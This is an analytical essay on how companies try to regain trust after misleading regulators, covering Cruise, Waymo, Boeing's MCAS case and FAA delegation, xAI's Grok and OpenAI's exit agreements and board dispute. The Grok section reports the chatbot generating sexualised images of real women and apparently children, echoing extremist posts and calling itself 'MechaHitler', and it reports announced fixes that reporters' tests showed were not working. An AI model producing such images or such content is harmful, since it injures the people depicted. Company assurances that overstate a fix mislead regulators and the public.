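Cruise paused driverless operations across the United States two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and that Cruise announced 900 job cuts in December, about a quarter of its workforce. Eleven employees who had some part in the regulatory briefings had left by January.

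That month Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's findings and apologised. It said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public", according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise apologised for poor judgement and leadership rather than for deceit. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, that kind of apology worked best for the job applicant.

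Cruise's actions gave regulators more evidence to judge it by. Prosecutors gave the company credit for publishing the findings, sharing privileged documents and removing the employees responsible, all of which they could check. Quinn Emanuel had also recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, which would make it harder to blame a paralegal for a faulty one.

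Cruise appointed a new chief safety officer in February 2024 and a new chief executive in June. Its cars returned to Phoenix roads that spring, first with people driving and then with safety drivers supervising the software. Dallas, Houston and parts of the Bay Area followed. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides when GM ended the robotaxi programme on 10 December 2024.

### Lost trust or cost?

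GM said expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year by moving the remaining work to driver assistance for privately owned cars.

The cost explanation is plausible. Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. GM also supported Cruise for 14 months after the crash and put in another $850 million in June 2024, so the loss of trust did not make GM withdraw immediately.

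Yet the suspension made the costs harder to justify. Cruise kept paying engineers while it had no driverless service, and it had to win back permits before it could grow. Its main rival, Waymo, was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week by autumn 2024, so some of the competition GM cited had grown while Cruise was off the road. GM's commitment was probably fragile because robotaxis were so expensive, and it might have left eventually anyway, but the loss of trust probably made it leave sooner. Because it left so soon, nobody found out whether the new managers and reporting duties would have made Cruise trustworthy.

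### Waymo's published crash data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes a downloadable list of its crashes, along with the number of miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. Outsiders can compare the list with the crash reports that NHTSA requires companies to file. The figures through the end of 2025 cover about 170 million miles. Waymo calculates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

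Waymo's researchers have also published their methods and results in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with Swiss Re's records for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

Critics point out that Waymo's staff wrote or co-wrote most of this research and chose the human benchmark, which affects the results. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for any-injury crashes by nearly half to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 80% reduction would be about 70%, which is still large. Critics also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and that Waymo has driven relatively little on motorways or in snow.

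There is too little data to draw conclusions about deaths. The US has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about two deaths in 170 million miles of average driving, and the number could easily be zero or four by chance.

Good average safety figures can also hide particular faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and NHTSA closed its investigation that July. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day and that the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6. It also said its modeling showed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. NHTSA opened an investigation instead of relying on that account. Waymo's cars kept running during the investigation,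 whereas California had taken Cruise's off the road. However, the woman in the Cruise case was much more badly hurt than the child.

Waymo's assurances have faced a more severe test around school buses. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, including at least five after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, but violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. The district's buses carry their own cameras, so it could discover that the first software update had failed without Waymo's data.

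## Boeing: a regulator takes back trust and returns part of it

California suspended Cruise's permits over its omissions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, can adjust its trust in Boeing in smaller steps, because it decides which official safety checks Boeing may do on its behalf. It took away one of those checks after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and gave it back in stages, finishing in July 2026. Meanwhile, the Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, decided that the company had broken the agreement that put the charge on hold, and then dropped the case.

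### Boeing employees who sign for the government

Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a company's own staff do certification work and sign documents for the FAA. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. But Boeing pays the unit's members, and they work beside colleagues responsible for delivering aircraft. The FAA delegates partly because it has too few people to do all the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head told senators that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

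The FAA approves the design of each model. Each aircraft that Boeing builds to that design then needs an airworthiness certificate, which is issued at the last stage of production and confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing deceived the FAA about a design, but the power it lost and regained was the power to certify individual aircraft.

### What two Boeing pilots hid

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally make. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. At first MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum speed to 20% of the speed of sound, so MCAS could activate at nearly any speed, including around takeoff and landing.

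Boeing disclosed this to the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not to the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. If that group chose "Level B" training, pilots could learn the differences from older 737s in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" would have required a full-flight simulator. Boeing later estimated that avoiding simulator training had saved it $243.6 million.

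The training group provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, believing that MCAS worked only in the unusual turn. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered MCAS's wider range in a simulator, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), whose facts Boeing admitted. "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague, who replied that nobody had told them. A week later he asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report, saying that it operated outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January. The group agreed, so neither its report nor airlines' manuals mentioned MCAS. His honest mistake had become a deception, as Cruise's "complete stop" line did.

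Boeing's admission is firm evidence against the company but not against the pilot. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022 after his lawyers presented him as a scapegoat. Boeing also did not admit that the deception caused the crashes. According to the case history in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Reed O'Connor made that connection in October 2022, when he ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the victims' families.

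### An agreement without a monitor

Under the January 2021 agreement, prosecutors put a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States on hold for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled the estimated saving on training, so the penalty alone only cancelled Boeing's gain. The worldwide grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more.

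Boeing also promised to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud and report on it to prosecutors. The prosecutors decided that an independent monitor was unnecessary. In their view, the misconduct was not widespread, senior managers had not helped with it, other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about MCAS, and Boeing had since reorganised its safety work.

Those are fair reasons to think the deception was isolated, but the prosecutors had also recorded reasons for doubt. Boeing had frustrated the first six months of their investigation. It also had a 1989 conviction over confidential military documents, a 2006 agreement over procurement fraud and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. None of these earlier cases raised its culpability score under the sentencing guidelines, which count only recent adjudications.

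Boeing's side later opposed adding a monitor, arguing that the system was working and that further reporting would be "duplicative" of the department's oversight. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, quoted this argument and found "a major disconnect" between Boeing's promises and how it had kept them.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secure it. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal.

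That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme throughout its operations. The main gap was in quality and manufacturing, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). Boeing said it had kept its promises. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally defends business, thought the accident had motivated prosecutors at least as much as any material breach had.

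The finding came from prosecutors rather than a court, so it is weaker evidence than Boeing's 2021 admission. It also concerned controls against fraud, and a monitor checking them might never have noticed a missing bolt. But a monitor could have reported the gap in those controls earlier, when Boeing still had time to fix it.

### A plea deal, then no prosecution

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Under the deal, it would have served three years of probation, hired an independent monitor for three years and spent $455 million on compliance, according to Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement*. A further $243.6 million penalty would have brought its total fine to the legal maximum. Victims' families objected that the punishment was too light and the monitor too weak.

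Judge O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He had earlier written that Boeing's might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that he found the deal too lenient and thought it gave the court too little control over the monitor. He also objected to a clause about diversity in choosing the monitor, so concern about Boeing's honesty was not his only reason.

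Because of the delay, the case passed to a new presidential administration, which signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025. The new agreement involved about $1.14 billion in penalties and other costs, but Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* called it a "much diminished settlement" because it had no guilty plea, probation or monitor. Boeing would instead hire a compliance consultant.

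Some families opposed the agreement, but prosecutors said that relatives of more than 110 victims supported it, preferred to avoid a trial or did not object. In November 2025 Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge because he thought the law did not let him refuse, though he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. He criticised the government for first demanding a monitor and then trusting a consultant chosen by Boeing. The families appealed. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to consultation and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case.

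### The FAA's path back to delegation

While prosecutors moved from a monitor to a consultant, the FAA kept its own inspectors in Boeing's factories and changed the company's powers step by step.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Takes over certificates for the 787 because of production faults |
| January 2024 | Limits 737 MAX production, then 38 aircraft a month |
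| May 2025 | Renews Boeing's wider delegation for three years |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue some certificates, in alternating weeks |
| October 2025 | Raises the production limit to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Backs an increase to 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates |

Fortune (2024) reported that after the panel blowout, the FAA reviewed 89 aspects of production at Boeing's 737 factory and the company failed 33 of them. Boeing said it would make sure employees who had broken its procedures understood their instructions. According to CNN, a separate report had found that employees feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

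When the FAA (2025) returned part of the task, it cited a review of Boeing's production quality and said the change would free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages. That month, it also proposed a $3.1 million fine for hundreds of quality violations from before and just after the blowout. The fine was the largest the law allowed and about an eightieth of the 2021 criminal penalty. The FAA also said that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's delegated representatives to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards. The representative apparently refused, and delegation depends on representatives being able to do so. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing paid in January 2026 but the payment did not become public until September.

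In July 2026 the FAA gave a more specific reason for returning the rest. Over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in weeks when Boeing issued certificates and weeks when the agency did. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described the decision as progress towards regaining regulators' trust. Boeing said it would keep working under FAA oversight to build safe aircraft.

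### What alternating weeks can detect

The comparison was a sensible test because aircraft from the same production lines should have similar faults whoever inspects them. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient than the FAA's, they should have reported fewer faults.

Comparing the two sides' findings works best for common faults. Suppose each side inspected 200 aircraft and one in four had a minor fault. Careful inspectors would find about 50 faults, and inspectors who overlooked half would find about 25, a gap too large to blame on chance. But if only one aircraft in 200 had a dangerous fault on average, even careful inspectors would have a 37% chance of finding none, because their batch might not contain any. Finding none would therefore do little to distinguish lenient inspectors from careful ones. These numbers are invented, and the FAA's announcement did not include the real ones.

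Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results. An opportunist in Sobel's model would behave well in those circumstances. The continuing inspections therefore matter more than the eight months of good results, because the FAA could use them to catch a later slip in Boeing's standards.

Matching the FAA's findings is also a modest standard, because the FAA did not catch the four bolts missing from the Alaska Airlines aircraft in its final check. The agency was issuing every 737 MAX certificate when Boeing delivered that aircraft. By then an interior wall covered the panel, so an inspector could have seen the empty bolt holes only earlier in production. This supports the FAA's argument for moving its staff to that stage.

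### Restored credibility or dependence

The FAA's decision is reasonable evidence that Boeing's final inspectors are about as careful as the government's at finding ordinary faults. It is much weaker evidence that Boeing would now volunteer an awkward fact about a design, which its pilots failed to do. The FAA seems to treat these as separate questions. When it approved the 737 MAX 7, a shorter model, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

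The argument that the FAA depends on Boeing is also strong. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. AIN (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to choose what to audit and did not require its inspectors to review the checks that show whether a supplier's first parts match the approved design. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that some Boeing workers inspected their own work, which the FAA acknowledged was a conflict of interest.

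A regulator with too few inspectors has a reason to delegate work to a company whether or not the company has earned its trust. Boeing is also the only US maker of large passenger jets, so the FAA cannot easily shut it down. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters he wanted to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the rules (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Closer collaboration could give the FAA earlier warning of problems or make it more deferential to Boeing.

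Inspection probably restored some of Boeing's credibility, but the FAA's approval is less informative than an outsider's would be because the agency needs Boeing's staff. The inspector general may provide an outside view. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the office opened a new audit in November 2026 of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers. The FAA promised to cooperate.

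The FAA has kept some control in the meantime. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing must pass an FAA audit before its new 737 production line can deliver aircraft. In November the FAA also ordered checks on 60 American-registered 787s because Boeing had no records confirming that the sealant in their fuel tanks had been inspected. Faulty sealant could allow lightning to ignite the fuel. The checks take about 34 hours of work and cost $2,890 per aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*).

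### Why AI is harder to inspect

The sealant order shows an advantage that aviation regulators have over anyone checking an AI developer. When Boeing's records are missing, an inspector can open the fuel tank and test the sealant years later. If an AI developer has no record of a safety test, an outsider can run a new one, but good results would still be weak evidence about rare failures.

The FAA also has settled standards. It approves a detailed design, and inspectors can then check each aircraft against it. No comparable design exists for a safe AI model, so two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model passes even when they have the same results. The FAA also has inspectors in Boeing's factories with legal authority over production, whereas AI companies have only begun to discuss placing outside evaluators inside their laboratories.

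Copies of an AI model are identical, unlike aircraft, so nobody has to check each one for missing bolts. That makes MCAS a closer parallel than the door panel. Boeing described the software accurately to the FAA's training group in 2015, then changed it, and the group relied on the old description. Outsiders who test an AI model run the same risk if the developer later changes the model without telling them.

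## Grok: assurances that the image tool had been fixed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and merged in 2025 with X, the social network where many people use it. In January 2026, after Grok had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on X, the companies announced a series of fixes to its image tool. Anyone with an account and a photograph could test these fixes, whereas checking Boeing's work takes an inspector who can enter the factory. Reporters and a Dutch nonprofit then tried the tool and found that it still produced such pictures.

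### Promises after the extremist posts of 2025

xAI had made promises about Grok's behaviour twice in 2025. In May Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. It promised to publish those instructions, review future changes and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

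Both explanations came from xAI alone. Outsiders could verify only one of its promises, the one to publish Grok's instructions, and it proved useful. In July they could read a recent line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and see when xAI deleted it. They could not check how many people were monitoring Grok's answers. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

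### Blaming users, then charging them

From around 29 December 2025, X users could alter any photograph on the site by typing an instruction to Grok. Many told it to undress women, and some to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the first 11 days. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), the Center judged 12,995 of the 20,000 sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children.

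Scaling up from the sample gives about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 seemed to show children. The second figure is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. The reviewers also had to guess ages. Vergnolle overstates the certainty of the estimate by describing it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

The first assurance came from Grok's account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Fatimah (2026) reported the post on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The account generates replies automatically, so the post is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had identified any lapses. The same day, X's safety team issued a statement that blamed users for their prompts, threatened to suspend them and offered no apology, according to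 Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying users. Payment makes abusers easier to identify, but it does not stop the tool from making abusive images.

### The block of 14 January

Five days later X's safety team said it had put in place "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The measures applied to everyone, including subscribers. X would also stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where that is illegal, according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (The Star, 2026). The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working.

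The statement about editing covered only the Grok account on X, but people could also use Grok through an app and a website. Many readers would have assumed it covered more. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described the change as disabling the chatbot's ability to make such images.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok between 14 and 16 January. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, clothed, and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told it that the subjects had not consented, and sometimes that they were shy or had been abused. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 17 of those 45, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

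*The Guardian* reported on 16 January that it had used Grok to make short videos of real women being stripped to bikinis and had posted them on X without any apparent moderation. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) described a think tank's finding that most of the Grok output it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding is weaker evidence about the fix, because the block covered only real people and xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the previous summer.

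xAI later said it had strengthened its safeguards again on 20 January. When the Reuters reporters ran 43 more prompts on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29. The rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, but if nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Reuters asked what xAI had altered between the two rounds and got no answer. To its questions about the images, xAI repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

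The reporters did find that Grok's public account no longer produced the pictures in such large numbers. The announcement of 14 January was therefore partly true if read literally, but badly misleading about Grok as a whole. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time, so a much stronger block was technically possible.

### A categorical denial in court

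Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February it demanded that xAI and X stop Grok from undressing people in images, and it sued later that month. In March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

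On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph, and Grok did not check for consent. The judgment treats the lawyers' letter as sent the same day, though PPC Land dates it to 6 March. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the Amsterdam judge found the video raised "reasonable doubt" about how certain the companies could be that their measures worked.

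The companies' defence had other weaknesses. They argued that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee this. They admitted that they had not tested prompts specifying an underage person, because doing so would be illegal. That obstacle is real, but they had still declared something impossible without trying it. They also argued that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is the right party to prevent unlawful images.

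On 26 March the judge banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands unless they have explicitly consented, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. Offlimits (2026) reads the first ban as worldwide in effect, because Grok does not check where the people in a photograph live. X's regional block depended instead on where the user was, so it would not protect a Dutch woman from someone in a country without a law against such images.

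Each company that disobeys the order owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge observed that the companies would pay nothing if their safeguards worked as they claimed. The penalty gives xAI and X a reason to fix Grok, but it doesn't show whether they believed their own denial, because the court imposed it. If they had volunteered for such a penalty, that would have been evidence that they did.

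The ruling is an interim court finding and does not finally settle liability. It establishes that the companies' denial was doubtful but leaves open whether they knew it was false. Failing to block the images could be a competence violation, but presenting a claim as certain when nobody had tested it is closer to an integrity violation, even if the lawyers believed it.

### What an outsider can test

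Reuters and Offlimits didn't need leaked documents or xAI's cooperation to test its assurances. A claim that Grok "cannot" do something is also unusually easy to refute, since a single picture is enough. xAI could have made a more modest claim, for example that Grok refused 95% of a published list of prompts, which outsiders could then have run themselves.

Even so, the Reuters reporters often could not tell from their tests whether a safeguard had worked or the software had failed. In the 24 cases where Grok did not give them what they asked for, it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In others it did not respond, showed an error message or produced pictures of different people. A test result also goes out of date once the developer changes the software, as with Boeing's MCAS.

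The law also limits testing. A reporter can give a colleague a photograph to test the tool with, but nobody can lawfully try to generate child sexual abuse material to see whether a filter works. The public therefore has to rely most on xAI's word about the most serious content, and in this case the company had not run that test either.

Claims about internal assessments are even harder to check. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Outsiders could not repeat the assessment behind that rating, and they had little reason to question the rating until the pictures appeared.

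### What regulators took on trust

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X made commitments about its safeguards. Because the blocks came first, any delay hurt the company. But a government that lifts a block in return for a promise gives up much of that pressure before it knows whether the company will keep the promise. The Dutch test in March does not prove that X broke these commitments, because Grok's restrictions varied by country.

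Regulators in Britain and the EU left the service running while they investigated. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. When X announced the block, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" and kept investigating. It sent X legally binding demands for information. In February and March its researchers planned to test X and Grok from Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

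Ofcom could not test everything that Reuters had. In February it said that Britain's Online Safety Act mostly does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic or users can share them with each other through the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service, where much of the problem remained after 14 January, was creating illegal images. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI.

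The European Commission said it would "carefully assess" X's changes and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out two main questions about Grok: whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it had sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. Fixing the tool later cannot settle the second question, which concerns what X did before the release.

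| Authority | Position in late 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | Interim ban issued in March | €100,000 a day for each company that disobeys, up to €10 million each |
| Ofcom | Investigation open, with no provisional finding by mid-October | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission | Investigation still open in early December | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

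Other dealings between X and these regulators are easy to confuse with the Grok cases. The Commission's €120 million fine concerned transparency, and the US government has joined Musk's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In May Ofcom accepted commitments from X on hate and terrorist content. These are separate from the Grok investigation, according to Figueiredo (2026), *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*. X said in its first quarterly report under those commitments that it had met its targets for reviewing complaints faster. Ofcom still had serious concerns about such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

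Ofcom's own checks led to one confirmed repair, though the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X remained visible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and in October Ofcom set aside the part of its case about protecting children from harmful content so that it could concentrate on illegal content. Six days later Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), although Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law over Grok's images.

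An assurance that a fault is fixed can also help a company legally. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that the regulator can seek a court order to disrupt a service only while a breach continues (Griffiths, 2026). Stopping the breach therefore removes that threat, and if a company merely says it has stopped, the regulator must prove otherwise. Griffiths suggests a new power to order interim action in urgent cases.

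In the United States, Grok kept running with little federal intervention, though California's attorney general opened an investigation. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers in Tennessee sued in March, but their claims remain allegations.

### Whether the failed fixes changed use

The public failure of the fixes may have had little effect on how many people used Grok. Vergnolle cites an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. That quarter ended about two days after the editing feature appeared, so the estimate provides a baseline but cannot show how usage changed afterward.

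There is little reason to think disbelief alone would have driven users away. The people harmed were those in the photographs, and many of them may never have used Grok. A user who wanted to undress a colleague in a photograph would have welcomed the news that the block did not work. Reuters noticed a decline in public images after X restricted the Grok account, which is better evidence that blocking a function works than that users had lost trust.

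Advertisers had more to lose from appearing beside such pictures, but many had left X years earlier. PPC Land cites estimates that X's annual advertising revenue fell from $2.43 billion in 2021 to $1.25 billion in 2025. In 2026, X tried to reassure advertisers with a guide that presented Grok as the core of its system for keeping their ads away from unsuitable posts and claimed brand safety scores above 99%.

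## OpenAI: exit agreements, boardroom candour and disputed compliance

Anyone with a photograph could test whether xAI had fixed Grok, but most of OpenAI's disputed statements concern things outsiders could not see, such as its contracts with departing staff, how it divided its computing power and what its chief executive told colleagues. Others concern what its own safety rules mean. The evidence ranges from signed documents to a watchdog's allegations, and none of it is a court finding of deception.

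### Equity in exchange for silence

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, often the larger part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he doubted OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal made his doubts more credible, because someone who didn't sincerely hold them would probably have signed to keep the money.

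Sam Altman, the chief executive, responded on X within a day or so. He admitted that the exit papers had included a provision for cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. A few days later, Vox published company documents that made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

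Altman's admission and the documents establish that the provision existed, but not whether he knew about it. His signature counts against him, but chief executives do sign long legal papers without reading every clause. Pleading ignorance also presents an integrity violation as a competence violation, the kind for which an apology works best.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. Outsiders could check this by asking the former employees. In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting wrongdoing to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected such reports.

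The exit agreements made OpenAI's other safety claims harder to judge. If many people leave a company and none of them complains about its safety work, their silence is normally mild evidence that the work is sound, but it is very weak evidence when complaining could cost them most of their savings. The threat had this effect whether or not OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's equity.

### A fifth of its computing power

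In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests.

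Leike's statement is good evidence of a shortage, since he ran the team and spoke under his own name. The claim that OpenAI broke the pledge rests on the anonymous accounts, so it remains an allegation. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just in one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for work on controlling superhuman AI, which is much narrower than safety work in general.

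Even on the narrower reading, the pledge would be hard to break. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have to give the effort 20 units by July 2027, and it could provide almost all of them in the last year. If its total grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of the total. Many people who heard "20%" probably thought a fifth of the company's computing power would go to safety from then on. OpenAI gave no schedule and no method of counting, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it was on track.

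### "Not consistently candid"

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. According to the summary, the old directors had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman apologised for handling a dispute with one director without enough grace and care, but not for dishonesty.

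The summary does not establish whether the board's charge was true. A board can lose trust in an executive whether or not the executive was honest, and conduct that does not require dismissal may still include misleading people. OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report, whereas Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's, so outsiders could find the remark about having "dodged a bullet" and draw their own conclusions.

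Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusions. Toner had direct knowledge of what Altman told the board, but she was not under oath and was defending her own decision.

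### Murati's testimony and the Musk verdict

Sworn evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later left, and now runs its competitor xAI. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. OpenAI replied that it needed far more capital than a nonprofit could raise and that Musk had once supported a commercial structure.

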